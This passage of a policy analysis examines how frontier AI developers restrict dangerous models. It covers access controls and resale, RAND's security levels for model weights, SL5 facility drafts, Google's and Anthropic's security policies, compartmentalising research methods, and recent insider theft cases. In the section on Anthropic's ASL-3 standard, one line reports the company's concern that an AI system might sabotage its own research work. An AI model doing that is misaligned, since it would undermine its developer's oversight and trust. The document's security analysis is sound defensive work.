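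Countries face the same problem. RUSI warns that users outside the United States can lose a model overnight if the US government wants it, as happened in June 2026. It expects some governments to respond by relying more on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. That would undermine the restriction by drawing more money and talent into models that nobody can restrict. It is also awkward that foreign operators of critical systems need a review involving the US government to get top-tier access, even if their own government would vouch for them.

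Subsidies and limited tools can help smaller defenders without giving everyone direct access. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. A small hospital may have no one who can use the model well, so the training and support could help it more than the discount.

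### Fixes that lag behind discoveries

Glasswing made flaws much easier to find but did less to speed up repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75 (14%). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 flaws (6%), apparently counting all severities.

These percentages make the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and new reports lower the percentage before anyone has had time to act on them. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Many of them are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports.

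Companies did much better at patching their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could change the code directly instead of reporting flaws to a volunteer and waiting. So the bottleneck in open source seems to be people and procedure more than model quality, and a stronger restricted model would not remove it.

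A five-month lead also leaves defenders little time. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish it, which would take up more than half of that lead, and users then have to install the fix. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. Anthropic has said that it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users. On this evidence, Anthropic should have made that change at the start, and the next developer to withhold such a model should arrange for repairs before it starts looking for flaws.

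### Resold access and weaker competitors

An approved customer can resell access to people who haven't passed the identity check. Resale also spreads the cost of cheating. Suppose it costs $5,000 to set up a convincing front company and get it approved. An amateur with $1,000 couldn't afford that, but a reseller with a hundred customers could cover the cost by charging each of them $50. Once one professional has beaten a check, it may therefore stop very few amateurs, even if almost none of them could have beaten it alone.

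Developers can make resale harder by limiting what an approved customer can pass on. Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers. Approved organisations need separate permission to serve clients through the programme, and even then the clients cannot prompt the model themselves. Access keys in the lowest tier expire within seven days, which makes a stolen key worth less, and from 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting such keys in that tier. These rules do less against an approved user who is willing to sell, since that person can renew the access each time. Detecting such a user requires monitoring for use that doesn't fit the work they described, such as activity around the clock or against unrelated targets.

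Because safeguards are uneven, as the *AI Security Leaderboard* found, a misuser can also avoid strict companies. Suppose ten companies offer similar models. Nine of them each stop a given misuser with 99% probability, and the tenth does so with 50%. If the outcomes are independent, someone who tries all ten fails only about 46% of the time. If the nine careful companies all improve to 99.9%, the misuser fails about 50% of the time. If the tenth company instead matches the others at 99%, the misuser fails about 90% of the time.

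A company that spends more on its own safeguards may therefore do little for public safety as long as a careless competitor offers the same capability. FAR.AI, which publishes the leaderboard, argues that companies with weaker safeguards could close the gaps it found with methods that other developers already use in their products and have described publicly.

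## Keeping model weights from a state

Controls on public use do not restrain a state that has copied the weights, so keeping a model from a state means securing every route to the weights. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing them, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Eight are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. Strong protection against one method doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so a developer with excellent network security can still lose a model because an engineer takes a bribe or because it forgot about a second copy.

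### What each security level adds

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to its five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor sign-in, access logs, regular software updates | Small; commercial products cover most of it |
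| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews, rewards for reported flaws | Applying good practice everywhere, without gaps |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A restricted interface to the weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, decoys | Researchers can no longer handle weights freely |
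| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardware limits on data leaving, encryption of weights in use, no personal devices nearby, vetting of investors | Slower work and redesigned data centres |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, formally verified hardware, very few trusted suppliers | Years of construction and probably government help |

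SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. At SL3, the developer must assume the attacker already has some access, so researchers work with the weights through software that lets them run experiments but makes copying difficult. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

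At SL4, the developer builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One example is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that is using them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it, although it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. SL4 also gives the security team the authority to overrule people who want to work faster. The developer needs to vet investors because one could promote a partnership that gives a hostile state legitimate access.

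RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. If each layer independently stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through 25%, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch off several of them, so the benefit would be smaller.

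An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but the definition of SL5 is more cautious and requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A limit on outgoing data is useful because it still works when other defences have failed. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. If the only connection out of the room is slow, an intruder who has complete control of the computers inside still needs a long time to copy the model:

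time to copy = size of the weights ÷ maximum outgoing rate

| Maximum outgoing rate | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years |

However, customers' answers leave through the same connection. If 100,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens a second, and a token takes up about four bytes, the service sends out 20 megabytes a second, or a terabyte in about 14 hours. To copy the model that quickly, an intruder would have to take over the entire output, and customers would notice. A much slower copy might go undetected for longer.

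This helps to explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely effective and hardly affected legitimate use, and others thought the opposite. Both could be right about different systems, since a small research team needs far less outgoing data than a popular product. The limits also weaken if developers learn to fit the same ability into a smaller model, because a model a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the time to copy.

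### Preparing for SL5

Some SL5 measures take so long to put in place that developers must start before they know whether they will need them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of these measures, written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, data centres and government. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, adapted from a US government catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose controls that depend on buildings, hardware and organisations that take years to develop, and left most of the quicker ones for later versions.

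The buildings resemble those where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They have interlocking double doors, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety rules require them. Metal shielding stops outsiders from reading the faint radio signals that computers give off. Racks holding the most sensitive models need additional shielding that cuts those signals to a ten-billionth of their power. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

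The weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a larger network that has no connection to the internet. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code must first pass tests and be digitally signed. They can experiment more freely in the surrounding network. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and staff must carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

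The chips that run a model have to protect its weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks. A developer cannot add such features later, so it has to persuade the chipmaker to include them while the chip is being designed, which may be years before anyone can buy it.

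Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Applicants for the top two levels and their referees must give interviews, and the company repeats its checks on top-level staff every 13 months. But a private company cannot search government intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough. Training data still has to enter the isolated network from outside, and they have no reliable way to detect malicious material hidden in it. They also question how much assurance a building's certification would give, since the developer's own security chief would issue it.

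A developer could not sell public access to a model kept on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose models are close to automating AI research and are worth more to the company used internally than sold as a product. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If he is right, that capability could arrive before the earliest date the task force hopes SL5 will be possible.

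*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Nevo, who was also lead author on RAND's study, proposed a national programme to speed this up. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation. The US government would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. It would then build full-scale sites for "tens of billions" of dollars and run them through partnerships like those used for its national laboratories. Every three months, agencies would also attack the strongest systems to find weaknesses before a foreign state did, using methods that commercial testers cannot legally or practically copy.

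Spending tens of billions of dollars on the sites could be reasonable, even though RAND allows only $1 billion for the largest attacks, because the sites would protect many models for many years and much of the money would probably go on computing capacity that developers need anyway. The extra cost of the security would be a more useful figure, but Nevo does not give it separately. Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security if left alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that pays for strong security may fall behind competitors that don't.

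### Who gains and who can steal

Few models need SL5, and a developer choosing a level should ask whether the people who would benefit from the weights are able to steal them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended only SL2 for a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google accepted that the theft of such a model could be very damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build. But it thought the people who would gain most were unlikely to be as capable of theft as a criminal syndicate.

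This is a good argument against spending billions to keep a model from amateurs who could never break in. Its weakness is that the thief and the user can be different people. Suppose a syndicate has a 5% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and a 20% chance of then selling or leaking them so widely that anyone can get a copy. Each year there would be a 1% chance that amateurs everywhere could get the model without stealing it themselves. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do. Nevo criticised an earlier version of Google's policy on similar grounds, pointing out that SL2 does not protect against syndicates or insiders.

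The argument also leaves out what a state might gain for its own weapons programme. Google defines the threshold by how much a model helps people with low or medium resources, so a model that greatly helped a state laboratory but not an amateur would not reach it.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the recommendation in April from SL2 to a new level, SL2+. The new level adds protections against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a round-the-clock response team. Google said the change was meant to protect against "non-state actors and insider threats", but it kept its earlier argument almost word for word. The policy therefore still describes the people likely to benefit from stolen weights as poor at stealing them, even though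 it now recommends protection against more capable thieves. These positions are consistent if Google now worries that a capable thief might pass the model on, though it does not say so explicitly.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the change because insiders are increasingly recognised as a serious risk. It also criticised the policy for still depending on Google's judgment, with little outside accountability. This dependence matters for security because Google has adopted the aims of RAND's levels but not RAND's lists of measures. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

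Google also recommends SL2+ for models with hacking ability, but for a different reason. Although it recognises that powerful states might want such a model, it relies on automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. This seems optimistic about organisations that take years to replace vulnerable equipment, but a state that can already hack well may gain less from the model than a criminal would.

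The attackers most able to steal a model that automates AI research would also gain the most from it, because a leading state may have both an intelligence service to steal the model and the chips and engineers to use it. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google at a similar cost. It recommends only SL3 for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from many models built into the company's working methods, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own. If a model can fully automate the research, Google fears that a thief with enough computing power could soon use it to build a far more dangerous one.

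SL4 still looks low for this purpose, because it is meant to stop only a leading state's standard operations. A state that believed automated AI research would decide its future would surely make stealing the weights one of its few top priorities, and stopping top-priority operations requires SL5. Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 for automated AI research. Google's reluctance is understandable, since SL5 does not yet exist and SL4 already slows research, but neither reason reduces the threat from such a state.

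### The insiders ASL-3 excludes

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed the standard to protect weights from thieves who do not work for a state. The main controls limit outgoing data, require two people to authorise sensitive actions, and restrict which software can run on staff computers. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) also lists measures the company was planning in October 2024, such as fake model weights to expose intruders and regular searches of its premises for listening devices.

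In the same month that it activated the standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it had to stop. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the weapons risk that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access, and it judged that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. For automated research at the level ASL-3 covered, it was more concerned that the AI system itself might sabotage the company's work, which would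 not require stealing the weights.

One objection to the change is that most people who work directly on a leading model are sophisticated by any ordinary standard, so the exclusion might cover many of the employees best placed to steal it. RAND, by contrast, includes insiders in SL3. The timing also looks bad, because relaxing a requirement just before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to suspect that the company fitted the standard to the security it already had, even if the change was justified.

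Anthropic's comparison with jailbreaks also depends on how long each kind of failure lasts. The company can retrain its classifiers to block a new jailbreak, but it cannot recall leaked weights. Suppose that in any year there is a 50% chance of a serious jailbreak that lasts three weeks, and a 2% chance that an insider publishes the weights:

expected exposure from jailbreaks = 50% × 3 weeks = 1.5 weeks a year

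expected exposure from a leak = 2% × weeks until the public could get an equivalent model anyway

The leak adds about half a week of expected exposure if an equivalent open-weight model would appear after 26 weeks, and in that case Anthropic is right to worry more about jailbreaks. It adds more than five weeks, and becomes the larger problem, if other developers would have kept the capability private for five years. These probabilities are invented, but the exclusion seems easier to defend for a capability that is about to spread anyway, and harder to defend for biological weapons if developers succeed in keeping the relevant models closed.

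Even when the standard excludes an insider, two-person approval still hinders a skilled employee acting alone, and monitoring may catch one. But Anthropic no longer has to show that these measures would be enough.

### What Anthropic recommends and what it promises

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

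| Capability | Anthropic's plan for its own models | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help with new weapons that could far exceed past catastrophes | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and propose ways to detect such threats early | Roughly SL4 |
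| Automated research that greatly speeds up progress | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development that AI systems check for threats | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

For the two more dangerous capabilities, the industry recommendation calls for security against much more capable thieves than ASL-3 is meant to stop. Anthropic does not promise to meet it if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer stops to build stronger protections while others carry on, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development and the more careful developer will lose its influence. By April, Anthropic had launched the security research projects in its plan, which aim to find unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers.

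The reasoning is more persuasive when applied to pausing development than to securing weights. A company can improve its security while still training models, although the strictest measures will slow it down. If its model is the best in the world, better security keeps that model from thieves regardless of what competitors do.

Anthropic partly recognises this. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors close to such a model have strong protections, it promises to match their overall level of protection. It makes no promise to delay if several developers are close together and at least one is careless, which seems the most likely case with competitors only months apart.

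### Developers under a common safety regime

Anthropic's SL4 recommendation has an unusual condition that developers would only have to defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Those inside it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

The purpose of restricting a dangerous model is to keep it from anyone who would run it without safeguards. If two developers have to apply the same strict safeguards, and inspectors can confirm that they do, a theft between them is a serious commercial crime but need not cause a catastrophe. If an agreement extended this arrangement to every state able to mount a top-priority operation, the strongest remaining thieves would be less capable, and SL4 might be enough after all. The agreement could then save its members much of the cost of SL5.

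This depends mostly on whether the regime is credible. A state that breaks an agreement by stealing a model may also break it by running the model in a secret facility, where inspectors cannot see which safeguards the state applies. The regime would have to bind intelligence services and armed forces as well as companies, because a company's promise does little to restrain its government. Inspectors would also need a way to find large stocks of undeclared chips.

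Even a well-behaved thief creates a second copy that outsiders can steal. If three developers hold copies of a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its copy to an outsider in a given year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Members would therefore still have reasons to protect their weights from each other, though less urgent ones. Until such a regime exists, a developer should plan as though its most capable rivals are not members.

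### Raising the cost of theft

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought that SL3 was enough to stop everyone. Past breaches of American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, both of which took security very seriously, support the first view. These breaches show that strong defences can fail, but not how often they succeed, because states rarely announce that they tried to steal something and gave up.

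Security can still be worthwhile if it slows theft or makes it take more of a state's resources. Even a leading cyber power can mount only a handful of top-priority operations. If a developer moves from SL3 to SL4, a state that could have stolen the model in a routine operation may have to give up another top priority to do so. Many states would decide that the model wasn't worth that, especially if they could wait for an open-weight equivalent or distil much of the model's ability through ordinary accounts.

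But the cost of theft deters states least where society most needs it to. A state probably won't spend $1 billion to steal a slightly better coding model, but that is a low price for a model that it expects to automate AI research and so give it a lasting military advantage.

Delay has a similar limit, because it helps only if the developer also finds intruders and removes them, so that they have to start again. If breaking in takes two years instead of two months, the model that the state originally wanted will be out of date, but the intruder can take the latest one instead. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for monitoring and realistic test attacks as well as stronger defenses against break-ins.

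These security measures do not protect a developer from its own government, which may be able to order the company to hand over its weights. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and warns that protecting them will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

### What security buys when rivals are months behind

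If a rival will build an equivalent model in six months, perfect security delays that rival by at most six months. Google accepts a version of this point and allows lower security when other publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker protection, because the extra security would achieve little. As with safeguards against misuse, one careless developer can also make much of the others' security spending useless.

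State-grade protection might cost billions and take years to build, while the secret lasts only months. For a fixed capability, such as helping an amateur make a known weapon, this is a strong argument against very expensive security.

Automated AI research is different because a short lead can grow. Suppose a developer and a rival state have similar computing power, and the developer is six months ahead when it builds a model that doubles its research speed. If the weights stay secure, the developer makes twelve months of ordinary progress in the six months the state needs to build an equivalent model. The state makes only six months of progress in that time, so the lead grows from six months of ordinary progress to twelve. If the state steals the weights on the first day, the developer's lead in models disappears at once, and the state speeds up its own research with a model the developer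 paid to build.

Real research would not double in speed overnight, and the state would still lack some of the developer's tools and methods. The example also assumes that the developer's lead is good for everyone else, which depends on how carefully the developer uses it. But it shows why a six-month lag can make SL5 pointless for one capability and valuable for another.

Strong security also protects against sabotage, even after rivals catch up. A state with access to a developer's systems could insert a hidden weakness into a model that hospitals, power companies and armed forces will use, then wait for a war to exploit it. Nevo notes that the developer's profits would not suffer in the meantime. A developer that decides against SL4 because its rivals are close should therefore still pay to control who can alter its models and to check regularly for unauthorized changes.

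## Keeping research methods from a state

A state that fails to copy a model's weights can still try to learn how the developer made them. Limiting the rate of outgoing data does little to prevent this. At 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than three years to send, but a 300-word description of a training method, at about two kilobytes, would take a fifth of a second. An employee could just as easily memorise the description and repeat it in conversation.

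A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers but can't confine methods in the same way, because researchers have to discuss them and write code with them. Methods therefore spread through code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who use them. In their July 2026 RAND study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat security for methods as an addition to security for weights. Guarding the weights also helps protect the methods, because a thief who has the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

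Twenty experts contributed to the study, half of them in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and how well defences would work. The team then looked for defences that seemed too weak or too strong. Its final list has 44 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a secret, in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Five of the six new ones depend on watching, listening or talking: exploiting former employees, drawing information out of someone in conversation, looking over a shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance from outside it. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model gives away secrets.

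The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, the use of people as sources, as the top threat. They worried about bribed employees, but also about loyal ones who say too much at a conference. Most of the participants were security specialists, with one listed under AI research and one under AI safety, so the study is probably better evidence on how secrets leak than on how secrecy affects research.

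### What makes a method easy or hard to protect

Some methods can be described in a few sentences, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code. The longer ones are harder to steal, but short ones can be just as valuable. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, is simple enough that, according to the workshop participants, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

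A method is also harder to keep secret when more people need it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.2% chance of passing it on in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If 20 people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4%. With 200 people it is 33%, and with 1,000 it is 86%. Many of the most useful methods are near the high end of this range, because engineers throughout the company have to apply them.

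Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also consider where a method is recorded and whether outsiders can observe it. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model. But when a company first sells a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, every rival learns that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. It makes little sense to spend heavily on hiding a method that the product will reveal.

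A method's value to a thief depends on how easily it transfers to other models and on its shelf life, which can range from weeks to years. If rivals will probably find a method within six months, a secure building that takes two years to construct will be finished too late to protect it. Such a building is worthwhile only for a developer that expects to keep producing valuable secrets.

### What a thief can do with it

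A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but the size of the improvement depends on the thief's resources. If a method makes each chip three times as productive, a state with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 200,000 more, while an amateur with eight gains 16. The state also has engineers who can adapt the method to its own systems.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate how good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware,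 so even a very efficient developer needed resources far beyond those of an amateur.

The exception is still a method that a small team can apply to a downloaded model with few resources. Some of these methods retrain the model on a small amount of data, and others use better prompts or software that lets the model plan and use tools. If such a method made downloaded models much better at hacking, the developer would have to keep the method from criminals as well as states, even if it had no other use.

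As with weights, an amateur who steals an expensive training recipe can sell it to someone who has the chips to use it.

### Five levels of protection

The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. Each includes the measures below it and the corresponding protection for weights.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | How it divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
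| ISL1 | Amateur attempts | No special rules | Intrusion detection, private AI models for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists | Labelled documents, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable drives |
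| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments | Isolated networks, travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Cleared staff, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

The first two levels change daily work very little. Researchers at ISL2 mostly use their own judgment about which colleagues need to hear about a sensitive result. At ISL3, the company decides this in advance by listing the compartments and their members. Software enforces the lists and monitors the movement of information between compartments. This is a noticeable burden, but defence contractors already work in a similar way.

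Restrictions become much heavier at ISL4 and extend beyond the office. Staff must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships, and do any remote work from approved, fixed locations. They must also take holidays, partly because whoever covers their job may uncover irregularities. The company may plant false details in its documents to trace leaks. It also bans AI coding assistants that run outside its own systems, which could seriously hamper programmers who depend on them. Even an administrator with special privileges in one compartment cannot open files in another.

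At ISL5, a researcher can work on the most protected methods only in approved, isolated buildings, and different compartments buy equipment through separate suppliers. The company makes no exceptions when a system fails or a deadline is close. The definition of ISL5 is as cautious as that of SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the buildings and staff vetting to take years.

A developer can protect different assets at different levels. The study gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

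The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, the need for compartments, and the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds thought these measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

The larger disagreement was about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity for a particular company. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would greatly reduce productivity. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival state, and strict secrecy would slow its research by 20%, or 2.4 months of progress a year. If secrecy reliably prevented a theft that would wipe out the whole lead, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of that theft was above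 40% a year (2.4 ÷ 6).

If the strict rules covered only a tenth of the research, the delay would fall to about a week a year and the break-even chance to 4%. The narrower rules would work only if that tenth contained most of what the state wants. The calculation also overstates the benefit of secrecy, since no level of secrecy reliably stops a leading state, but it suggests that a developer should apply the strictest rules to a few methods and exempt most of its staff.

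### What compartments can do

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets so that no one person or system holds all of them. Suppose a training method has four essential parts, 200 people know all of it, and each again has a 0.2% chance a year of leaking what they know. The chance of losing the whole method in a year is 33%. Now divide the staff into four groups of 50, each of which knows only one part. The chance that any given part leaks is about 9.5%, so:

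chance that all four parts leak = 0.095^4 ≈ 0.008%

Somebody still leaks something in about one year in three, but a single leak no longer gives away the method. However, someone usually has to make the parts work together. If five managers know all four parts, the chance of losing the whole method rises back to about 1%, and nearly all of that risk comes from them. A spy would do best to recruit one of these five, which is why ISL5 forbids anyone from working across the top compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that this separation is particularly hard in AI research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

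Compartments also do nothing for an idea that is too small to divide. The developer of such an idea can only tell fewer people.

### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project in the Second World War is the best-known test of compartmentalisation against a state. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) credits the project with pioneering or refining the practice. Most workers at the project's production plants did not know what they were making. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, talked much more freely because they needed each other's results.

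The project investigated more than 1,500 leaks. Its counterintelligence agents worked undercover, and one spent over two years as a hotel clerk. The Federation of American Scientists notes that several Soviet agents and sympathisers still infiltrated the project.

Soviet intelligence at first spent several frustrating years failing to recruit any of the people Moscow had originally named, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in an account published by the Nuclear Museum. For a couple of years its best information came from Britain, which had partly merged its own programme with the American one. Britain then sent senior scientists to Los Alamos and other American sites. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy who knew the bomb's design in detail. The Americans had carefully divided up their own secrets, then relied on an ally's judgment about whom to trust with them. An AI developer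 similarly relies on another organisation's judgment when it shares its methods with a cloud provider or a commercial partner.

Some of the losses stayed hidden for decades. In 2019, Haynes and his fellow historian Harvey Klehr identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the engineer Oscar Seborer, who had passed on information about the bomb between 1944 and 1946. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that his role had remained hidden for 70 years. A developer that knows of no thefts therefore has only weak evidence that none have happened.

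The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, almost four years before American experts had expected it. The gap was due partly to successful spying and partly to a bad forecast. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union about one or two years, and think that it could have built a bomb within a few years without spies. It had capable physicists, and the United States had already revealed the most important fact, that such a weapon worked, by bombing Hiroshima.

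Compartmentalisation failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, though nobody knows how much more Soviet spies would have learned without it. The Soviet Union still needed mines, factories and trained staff, just as a state that stole an AI training method would still need chips. But getting the bomb a year or two sooner could matter a great deal. Without its spies, the Soviet Union would probably not have had one when the Korean War began in June 1950.

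Most of the atomic spies acted out of political conviction, so higher pay would not have stopped them. The Manhattan Project urgently needed scarce talent and could not be very selective in hiring. AI companies recruit under similar pressure.

### Recent thefts from AI companies

In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he began stealing it three years after joining the company, when a young Chinese firm was trying to recruit him. The material, which included chip designs, described the hardware and software that Google's data centres used to train large models. A company with engineers and money could use this information to build better systems for years, even though it does not cover training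 methods in the narrow sense.

In August, the judge upheld Ding's seven convictions for theft of trade secrets but threw out seven for economic espionage, because the evidence did not show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding still took thousands of pages from Google. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

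Another case, still before the courts in February, illustrates how a thief can avoid controls on copying files. The Department of Justice accuses engineers, including two former Google employees, of photographing hundreds of computer screens over several months. One allegedly took about 24 pictures of a work screen the night before a trip to Iran. The alleged secrets concern chip technology, but a photograph would capture a page of training code equally well, without triggering any limit on network traffic.

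On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that an engineer employed there since July 2025 was charged. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and product plans, and he had no authority to attend them. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that the room had no camera when someone installed the device. OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

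Prosecutors have since alleged that he had ties to the Saudi government, uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family (Al-Monitor, 2026, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). A court released him on bond in November, and his lawyer looks forward to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). None of the allegations has led to a conviction, and the original complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings.

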